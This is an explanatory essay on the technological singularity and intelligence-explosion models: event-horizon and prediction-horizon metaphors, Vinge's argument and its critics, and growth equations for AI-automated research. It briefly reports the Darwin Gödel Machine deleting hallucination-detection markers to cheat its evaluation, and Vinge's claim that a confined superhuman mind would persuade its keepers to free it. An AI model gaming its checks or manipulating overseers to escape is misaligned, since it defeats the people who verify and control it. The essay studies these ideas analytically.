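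Passing a point on an exponential curve is like crossing an event horizon only in that nothing special happens at that moment. The feature of a horizon that would matter most in a forecast is that nothing can return after crossing it. Evidence for such a point of no return would have to come from what people can still control, which no growth chart shows.

### "Past the event horizon"

The opening sentence of Altman's June 2025 essay, taken literally, would mean that there is no way back, that nobody could have noticed the crossing, and that one particular end is coming. Altman argues instead that progress in AI has begun to produce further progress. He cites scientists who say that AI has made them two or three times more productive, and calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He adds that the money AI earns pays for more computing infrastructure,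 and that robots may one day build the factories that make more robots.

These are reasons to expect faster growth. The closest Altman comes to arguing that there is no way back is his statement that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to systems such as GPT-4. Discoveries are hard to undo, but knowing how to build something doesn't force anyone to build it. The essay ends with choices still to make, such as solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence widely available. He also says that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go, so he isn't describing a fixed end.

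He remarks that the present is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Someone falling through the horizon of a large black hole could say the same, but so could anyone far from a black hole, so the remark is not evidence of being at a horizon.

Fortune (2025) wrote on 19 June that Altman "may indeed be right" about the horizon. Its example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. In some runs the system cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect its hallucinations. The researchers caught this easily because they could see every change to the code and the system could not alter the record. This is evidence of self-improvement, but it also shows that people could still inspect the system and presumably switch it off.

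### "Inside the Event Horizon"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture with this title at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), where the phrase occurs only in the title. In the lecture itself, he says that the singularity has begun and quotes Vinge's 1993 definition.

Clark defines the singularity more precisely in *Import AI 480*, as the period when scientific and technological progress outruns the rate at which humans can make sense of it. This definition compares two rates, and an exponential can satisfy it. Suppose that each year brings twice as many new results as the year before, while people can digest only as many each year as appeared in the first year. After five years, people would have done five of the 31 years' worth of reading, leaving a backlog of 26 years.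 The backlog would be finite, and it would shrink if discovery slowed enough or if AI helped people understand the results faster. So Clark's singularity is a threshold that people could cross in either direction.

His evidence that AI can do frontier science is strong. One example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first got a percentage score in the high 80s. It disputed some of the official answers, the experts found errors in their own calculations, and its score rose to 49 out of 50.

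That is weaker evidence that humans can't keep up, because the experts did follow the corrections. Clark's other example is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, that an AI system found on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Two cases can't show how large the backlog is across science, and Clark gives no measurement of it.

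The lecture's growth forecast also stays finite. In Anthropic's modelling of what Clark calls "singularity-esque conditions", US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. That would take growth of very roughly 8 or 9% a year, which is extraordinary for a rich country.

Clark ends by asking for restraint, "unusual and serious rules", and for developers to pace the technology or otherwise control it. These requests make sense only if people are not inside an event horizon. Inside the event horizon of the Milky Way's black hole, even the best possible manoeuvre would delay a traveller's arrival at the singularity by less than 40 seconds.

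### "On the eve of the singularity"

In December 2026 Altman told the podcast *The a16z Show* that "the SF crowd", the people in San Francisco who expect an imminent singularity, were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Someone falling into a black hole would pass the horizon before nearing the singularity, so the remark fits his 2025 essay, but it doesn't fit his statement in July 2026 that we were already in the singularity. He seems to be using the word loosely for a period of very fast change.

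In the same conversation as the December remark, Altman argued for common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, adds that Altman wanted to cap how much smarter than people AI becomes, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman didn't think the limit had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too. If a cap can preserve understanding and prediction, then the singularity in Vinge's sense can be avoided, or at least postponed, whereas the December remark, taken literally, would again mean a fixed end that nobody can avoid.

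Altman did support his claim about forecasting with an argument. In the abridged interview in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he could not now say with confidence what would happen in 2029. This describes a shrinking prediction horizon, the point in the future beyond which a forecaster's models stop being useful. Unlike an event horizon, a prediction horizon differs between forecasters and moves ahead as time passes, so forecasters never cross their own.

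## Does greater-than-human intelligence put a limit on prediction?

Vinge's reason for expecting forecasts to fail does not depend on any growth curve. Vinge never set the argument out formally in his 1993 essay, but it comes to this:

- Minds more intelligent than ours will come to drive events.
- We cannot foresee what a more intelligent mind will choose.
- So our forecasts will fail once such minds exist.

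The conclusion also depends on Vinge's unstated assumption that nobody can forecast an event without foreseeing the choices that lead to it. He put the conclusion most strongly in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kelly from about 1995, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### A story nobody could write

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human with enhanced intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the reference site Arbital, opens with Vinge's account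 of this.

By 1993 Vinge thought that other writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had run into the same problem. He wrote that they "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead. Later they came to think that only superhuman minds could run a galactic empire, and by the 1990s they thought the same of an empire within one solar system.

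But a novelist needs more detail than a forecaster. To write a convincing genius, an author has to supply the genius's clever ideas, whereas someone can forecast that a new drug will halve deaths from a disease without knowing the drug's formula. So Campbell's point about the story does not show that Vinge was right about the future.

### Would smarter minds drive events?

Vinge argued that people could not keep more intelligent minds out of power for long, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought confinement would fail. If a mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers, it has nearly two years to think for each of their minutes, and sooner or later it would offer them "helpful advice" that set it free.

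In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a symposium on Vinge's ideas for *Extropy Online*, the magazine of a movement of technological optimists. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments. In one, the philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace.

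The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that intelligence brings the wish or the ability to dominate, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. People are far more intelligent than bacteria, yet they coexist and neither really dominates the other. Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, perhaps because they preferred to live in different places. He suggested that superhumans might like the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster.

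These are good reasons to expect a slower and less complete change, but forecasts would still be unreliable in every area of life that the smarter minds did influence. More's point about delays suggests only that our models would work for longer.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict its exact move in every position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do must therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves. The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman player could not surprise them with a better move.

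Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win and had reason to think it often would. In Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1. So as the gap between two players grows, the weaker one gets worse at predicting the stronger one's moves and better at predicting the result. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

He illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, you give each one 5%. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks, while a strange move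 by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed.

A commenter on Arbital objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position every second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search. The limit on prediction is therefore practical and depends on the forecaster's time and tools.

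Chess makes forecasting look easier than it would be elsewhere, because everyone knows what a chess player wants. If we don't know a mind's aims, predicting that it will achieve them tells us very little. Yudkowsky partly answers this with the example of an alien machine that has pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that it moved energy efficiently even if we didn't know what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any aim, so we can expect a superhuman mind to want it.

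The other difference is that only the result counts in chess, whereas people have to live through the events that lead to a historical outcome. Vinge's worry still applies to those events. We might correctly forecast that a superhuman mind will build many power stations and still not know whether it will build them on our farms.

### What still binds a smarter mind

Nielsen pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Calling the future wholly unpredictable means that we have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another.

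Physics already lets us predict some limits on what a superhuman mind could do. Such a mind almost certainly could not send signals faster than light. Nielsen's other example, a 1982 theorem, shows that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so we can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans could achieve any goal that humans can state and whose success they can measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

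Economics gives weaker but more useful predictions. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes Hanson's model of an economy in which machines can replace skilled workers. Human wages fall with the price of the machines, and the economy doubles in months instead of years. Whether people's total income rises depends on whether they keep their share of the capital. Hanson could derive this without knowing what any machine would decide. But the model assumes that markets and property survive, and a sufficiently powerful mind might not respect either.

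In a symposium comment titled "Singularity and Predictability", the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that he thought Vinge had mixed together: very fast technological development, the creation of superintelligence, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. He accepted that the first two might happen without the third. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behaviour.

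Bostrom also thought we could forecast the outcome from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. It would have great power to shape the world, and he saw no reason why becoming more intelligent should change its basic goals. A superintelligence could in principle devote itself to making as many park benches as possible, although it is hard to see why anyone would build one that did. The forecast depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom treated failure to do this as a serious possible mistake, and nobody has yet shown how to avoid it reliably. Even if the builders succeeded, he added, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of the world would best satisfy those values, or what living in it would be like.

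Bostrom's strongest objection is that if Vinge is right and we can know nothing about life after the singularity, we could not tell which of our actions would make it better or worse, and so would have no reason to try to improve it. Sandberg had a similar complaint, that saying "we cannot predict anything" ends discussion just as "It is the Will of God" does. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list post from about 1997, Bostrom proposed keeping "singularity" for runaway change and calling the unpredictability "the horizon", partly because he hoped people would be less likely to use that word as an excuse to stop thinking. In *The Future of Humanity* he calls predictions about technology and society notoriously unreliable, but thinks it "misguided" to give up on prediction altogether.

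### Goldfish, and Vinge's reply

Vinge had compared our understanding of superhumans to a goldfish's understanding of us. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans have a general ability to use language and form concepts. He argued that this ability would let us understand a good deal about minds more capable than our own, just as people together already understand things that no single person does. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than ending at a wall, and he asked Vinge to tell his admirers to stop rebuking people who tried to look further.

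A distinction in Vinge's 1993 essay helps Hanson's argument. Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like ours but faster. He doubted that speed alone would bring deeper insight, and asked whether a dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human thought. People would struggle to keep up with a faster human mind, but they could understand its reasoning afterwards. The claim that we can't understand a smarter mind's choices therefore depends on what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", which he admitted was hard to describe.

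Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He now imagined a mind whose top level was not much deeper than a person's, but which drew on vast unconscious processing and so seemed to have extraordinarily good intuition. In a later post he restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and thought this could be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow enough for them to act.

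Hanson was disappointed because he had wanted a specific claim to test. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since "less understandable" adds a claim about degree, though Vinge did not say how much less.

Kurzweil thinks that seeing past the Singularity is difficult rather than impossible, and none of the objections above refute this. However, seeing fifty years ahead is difficult in any case, so he also needs to say how much harder the Singularity makes it.

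### A horizon that moves

A prediction horizon differs between forecasters and moves with them, so it is more like the horizon at sea than the event horizon of a black hole. An observer whose eyes are 2 metres above the water can see the surface up to about 5 km away, and one at the top of a 30-metre mast can see nearly 20 km.

Ships disappear over the horizon gradually. An observer whose eyes are 2 metres above the water begins to lose sight of another ship's hull at 5 km, but can in principle see the top of its 30-metre mast until it is about 25 km away. Forecasts similarly lose detail first. Nobody can list the moves of a chess game in advance, but people can still predict who is likely to win.

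Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the symposium, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer. He thought that for most people it had already arrived, since nobody had a useful model of how society and technology shape each other. *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (den Otter, 1998) quotes Michael Lorrey, who argued that nobody will ever reach the singularity because our ability to imagine the future should grow as technology amplifies our intelligence.

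Lorrey's conclusion holds only if forecasters improve as quickly as the world becomes harder to forecast. This depends partly on the shape of growth. Suppose a forecaster's models work until some quantity has grown to 100 times its present size. If it doubles every year, the models will work for 6.6 years. The same will be true next year, so the prediction horizon stays 6.6 years away. A forecaster whose models worked up to a factor of 10,000 could predict 13 years ahead.

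On the r = 2 curve, growing 100-fold takes 99% of the time left before the blow-up. The prediction horizon is therefore 9.9 years away when ten years remain, and less than a week away when a week remains. It shrinks to zero at t*. On a double exponential, the horizon also shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If Altman's prediction horizon really has shrunk from about twenty years to about three, steady exponential growth cannot be the whole explanation. Either change is accelerating faster than an exponential, or it is now of a kind that the old models do not cover.

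### Blow-up and unpredictability are independent

Vinge told the symposium that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had not meant. Sandberg lists "prediction horizon" and "infinite progress" as separate meanings of "technological singularity". Either could occur without the other, and Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

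A bouncing ball has a blow-up, and nothing mysterious happens after it. Suppose an ideal ball falls from a height of one metre and always leaves the floor at 80% of the speed at which it hit. It first lands after 0.45 seconds. Its next flight lasts 0.72 seconds, and each later flight lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. All the flights together take 3.6 seconds, by the formula D/(1 − q) with D = 0.72 and q = 0.8, so the ball makes infinitely many bounces within 4.1 seconds of its release. The number of bounces per second is about 5 divided by the time left, which is hyperbolic growth. Only about 38 of the bounces happen before the last thousandth of a second, and the other infinitely many happen during it.

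After that the ball lies still on the floor, as anyone could have predicted. Only the number of bounces is infinite, while the ball's height and speed fall to zero. A real ball stops after a finite number of bounces because it takes a few thousandths of a second to squash and recover each time.

The weather has no singularity, since no temperature or wind speed heads towards infinity, yet meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of rising warm air, simplified to three equations. Its solutions never leave a bounded region, but two solutions that start almost identically soon become very different.

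AI Impacts has calculated how far ahead anyone could predict a pinball's path. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about five-fold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million and is as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than to the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond 12 bounces. Measuring it 1,000 times less precisely would shorten the prediction by only about four bounces.

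In this case an exponential does produce a prediction horizon. The forecaster's error grows exponentially, and the horizon is the point at which the error reaches the size of the disks.

Markets can behave the same way. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which producers respond to the last price and buyers respond to what the producers supply. For some patterns of supply and demand, the price swings chaotically and small uncertainties grow exponentially. The model therefore has a prediction horizon even though it includes no superhuman intelligence.

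Machines could also surpass human intelligence through slow, steady progress. In the simplest model Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans score 100 on some scale, and machines score 40 and gain two points a year, machines will reach the human level in 30 years. Vinge's argument would apply once they passed it. People might still experience the change as sudden, because they notice differences among minds near their own level more readily than differences far below it. Chess programs passed the best human players after their ratings had risen in a roughly straight line.

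Finally, a growth equation with r above 1 can fail and leave us ignorant of what comes next. Sandberg summarises a population model that Rein Taagepera published in 1979, which includes technology and non-renewable resources. Population in the model first grows hyperbolically, and what follows depends on which of its conditions changes first:

- If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines.
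- If societies learn to recycle or stop using more resources per person, hyperbolic growth continues until something else intervenes.
- If population becomes very large while resources remain plentiful, it grows as a double exponential.

All three futures begin with the same hyperbola, so fitting it cannot show which one will follow, just as the 1960 fit could not.

The following table includes an ordinary savings account, whose growth is exponential and easy to forecast:

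| | What follows is easy to predict | What follows is hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time blow-up | Ideal bouncing ball | Hyperbolic population growth |
| No blow-up | Savings account at a fixed interest rate | Weather; pinball; a smarter mind that arrives on a straight line |

An exponential chart of computing power neither supports nor undermines Vinge's claim, because computing power could keep growing exponentially whether or not minds appeared whose choices we could not foresee. Sandberg thinks that historical growth data can probably neither support nor dispute the idea of a prediction horizon. He also notes that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. If most thirty-year forecasts fail anyway, a failed forecast is weak evidence that a smarter mind was the cause. A better test would be to compare forecasts in fields where machines already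 outperform people with forecasts in fields where they do not.

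## When models of AI improving AI contain a blow-up

Machines could overtake people without a blow-up, for example by improving by the same amount each year. But some models of AI research contain a blow-up, and in those models "singularity" has its mathematical sense. They build on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that did all intellectual work better than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether such a chain blows up depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build, and the argument includes neither.

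### Machines as computer scientists

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) put the feedback into equations. He assumed that computing improves faster when more computer scientists work on it, and that a machine as capable as a computer scientist counts as one. With people alone, he expected the cost of computing to halve every four years. Once there were as many machine scientists as human ones, he expected it to halve every two years.

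Let c be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on machines and a is a constant,

dc/dt = R × x and d(log x)/dt = a × c.

The first equation adds machines to the community, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the growth rate of x proportional to the size of the community. With a = 0.173, x doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations give

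dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the community follows the r = 2 equation, so it blows up for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community. The blow-up then comes after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.4, less than five times as long as with R = 1. (Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, which look like small calculation errors.)

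Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. With spending of $10 million a year, the blow-up would come 11 years after that, in about 2036, provided that somebody had also written the software. He thought infinity was "a bit high" and instead suggested a community at least 100 times its original size, which his equations reach about six weeks before the blow-up. He also wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, since this had so far needed a series of radically new technologies.

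Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If machines do all the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on, and all the doublings are complete by year 4. Solomonoff's paper doesn't contain this series, though it is often credited to him.

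Solomonoff's model assumes that twice as many scientists make progress twice as fast, and that progress never gets harder. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of scientists less than doubles the rate of progress, and that progress does get harder. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that his first assumption was too cautious for machines, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

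### Where the growth exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls as technology improves, and growth is slower than exponential. Exponential growth needs a growing workforce. If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 5% × λ/β a year.

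Now suppose that AI systems do all the research as well as people would, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research labour they supply per unit of computing power. With total computing power C,

L = C × A.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, everything before the last factor is constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The doubling also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The solution blows up if λ is larger than β.

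| λ | β | Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | Ratio λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Blow-up if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 15% longer | never |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | the same | never |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 13% shorter | year 7.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7% shorter | year 14.9 |

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But the equation may also overstate growth, because labour is its only input. AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power and can't always be replaced by more thinking.

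*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI speeds up research. It can improve in efficiency, which is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, or in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. The derivation above assumes that AI can do every research task from the start.

### Papers define r differently

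The letter r means different things in different papers on this subject. In Ord's paper it is the growth exponent. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 study of the same feedback, use it for the ratio λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Either quantity shows whether the equation blows up, because both are above 1 in exactly the same cases. But using one in place of the other gives the wrong date. The last two rows of the table have the same ratio, 1.4, and blow-up dates seven years apart. Treating that ratio as the growth exponent would put the blow-up at year 4.1.

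*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a quantity, R_AI, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. When R_AI is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades from one development cycle to the next. When it is above 1, the effect grows, but this doesn't imply a blow-up, because the length of a cycle can limit the growth and rising difficulty can end it. R_AI is different from the R in Solomonoff's equations, which is spending, and the r in Sandberg's equation for an S-curve, which is the early growth rate.

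### Infinite output or ever-faster growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. Type I is super-exponential growth in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date. Type II is a finite-time blow-up, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They put Kurzweil under Type I, and Solomonoff and apparently Vinge under Type II. That is doubtful for Vinge, who said he had not meant that anything would become infinite.

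Automating the production of goods leads to Type I growth. If machines can do every job, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and each year's savings buy more machines. The growth rate then includes a term equal to the savings rate times the level of technology. If technology improves by 2% a year, this term doubles every 35 years, so growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite.

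Automating research can produce a Type II growth explosion. Aghion and his co-authors suppose that machines produce all new ideas, at a rate of K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines, A is the level of technology, and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, so K grows along with A. The equation then behaves like dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which blows up in finite time if φ is above zero. Since φ corresponds to 1 − β and λ is 1 here, this is the same condition as λ > β, but the feedback runs through the whole economy instead of through software.

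People might be needed for some of the work. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, and AI does nine of them instantly while people do the tenth. The project becomes ten times faster, and no improvement in AI can make it any faster. After that one-off gain, research speeds up only as fast as people get better at the tenth step. Neither type of explosion occurs. Aghion and colleagues argue more generally that growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations. Computers became more than 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate.

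This conclusion depends on how easily plentiful machine work can replace scarce human work. In the ten-step project, it can't. A common alternative in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, assumes that doubling one input always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce the other inputs are. Under that assumption, a blow-up is possible even if AI does only half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research. (Philip Trammell pointed out an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a neater one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.) The ten-step project seems closer to research, where a missing experiment usually holds up everything that depends on it.

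The share of tasks that AI can do may also keep rising. If people do one step out of ten this year, half a step next year and a quarter of a step the year after, the project's speed doubles each year. Aghion and his co-authors find that this kind of steady automation makes exponential growth faster, as the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth would speed up further if automation sped up.

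How long the last tasks take to automate therefore matters a great deal. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulated an economy in which tasks are weak links in a chain. According to Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, AI may still deliver explosive growth in their model, but the weak links delay it by 75 years. Trammell and Korinek use the same two types of explosion in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a 2025 revision of their survey, they conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

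Another objection applies even if AI does everything. If φ is zero, the growth rate stays constant, and if φ is negative, it falls as technology advances. Evidence that innovation is getting harder on average points towards low values. AI might be a better fisherman, as Aghion and his co-authors put it, but it would not change what is in the pond. A last objection applies if each innovation still needs some human research. A company profits from an invention until somebody replaces it with a better one. If inventions replace each other almost immediately, nobody earns much from any of them, and companies lose the incentive to pay for that research.

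### Several feedback loops at once

A loop that is too weak to blow up by itself can blow up when combined with others. Suppose that research labour depends on the efficiency of both software and chips, and that AI does the research on both. If the two improve together, each doubling quadruples research labour, and the growth exponent becomes 1 + 2λ − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, software alone has an exponent of 0.7, so its growth rate falls, while software and chips together have an exponent of 1.2 and blow up.

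*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

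The assumption is less modest than the 5% makes it sound, because it also has AI doing all software research, which removes the hardest bottleneck in advance. Davidson and colleagues do consider bottlenecks, and find that the result still holds if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti disagree with them about whether it will, and in their model the tasks that need people take decades to disappear. The six years are best read as the time the feedback needs once software research no longer depends on people.

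*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a similar result for organisations. If they share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is.

### Each turn of the loop takes time

All of these equations let capability feed back into research continuously, but a new AI system can help with research only after people have designed, trained and deployed it. Ord's paper examines what happens to the blow-up when the feedback comes in discrete steps.

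Let Aₙ be capability after n turns of the loop, and suppose that each turn adds an amount f(Aₙ):

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If capability A starts at 1 and each round of improvement adds A², it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round. With one round a month, capability is an 834-digit number after a year, but it stays finite after any number of months. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with t in months, blows up after exactly one month, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

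A computer that solves the r = 2 equation in fixed time steps also continues past the blow-up date. This is an error if the process being modeled is continuous, but AI development happens in discrete steps, so the stepwise answer may be the right one.

Ord then lets the length of the steps vary. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth turn, which is how long that turn takes. He proves that capability blows up if and only if two conditions hold:

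- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Capability grows past every limit as the number of turns increases. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a limit, extra generations cannot push it past that limit. If the generation times have a finite total and capability has no limit, infinitely many generations finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

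| Generation times | Gain in each turn | Infinitely many turns by some date? | Capability without limit? | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month every time | adds A² | no | yes | no |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | multiplies A by 2^A | no | yes | no |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years | adds 1 | yes, by year 2 | yes | yes, in year 2 |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years | adds 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | yes, by year 2 | no | no |

The third row blows up even though no turn achieves more than the one before. The fourth row resembles the bouncing ball, which bounces infinitely many times in a few seconds and comes to rest on the floor. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In particular, if every turn takes at least some minimum time, whether a month or a second, growth can be super-exponential but cannot blow up.

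For this reason Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. In the first row, the average doubling time within each month shrinks towards zero, because a single turn eventually contains dozens and then hundreds of doublings. That is enough for super-exponential growth, but a blow-up also requires the turns to shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite.

The theorem gives conditions for a blow-up, but it's a poor guide to which process would be more dramatic. The process in the second row has no singularity, but if it starts at A = 1, capability is a 620-digit number after four turns, or about two years. That would be more worrying to live through than a process Ord uses to show how sharp the boundary is, which has generation times of 1/n^1.01 years and a gain of 1/n in the nth turn. Ord's process satisfies both conditions, so it has a blow-up, but the date is more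 than 100 years away. One year before that date, capability has risen by only about 460.

### How long the smooth equation stays accurate

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in steps. When they are 30 metres apart, each turn takes about a tenth of a second, as Ord points out, and we hear a continuous rise. A smooth equation is a good approximation as long as each turn adds only a small percentage. It fails when the doubling time it predicts falls to the time one turn takes.

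Suppose that capability follows the r = 2 curve and that its next doubling will take a year. On this curve the doubling time is always half the time left, so the blow-up is two years away. If the generation time is three months, the predicted doubling time shrinks to one generation when six months are left, after capability has grown fourfold. If the generation time is one month, this happens after a 12-fold increase, and if it is one day, after a 365-fold increase. Only two generations then remain before the blow-up. To stay on the curve, the first would have to double capability and the second would have to make it infinite.

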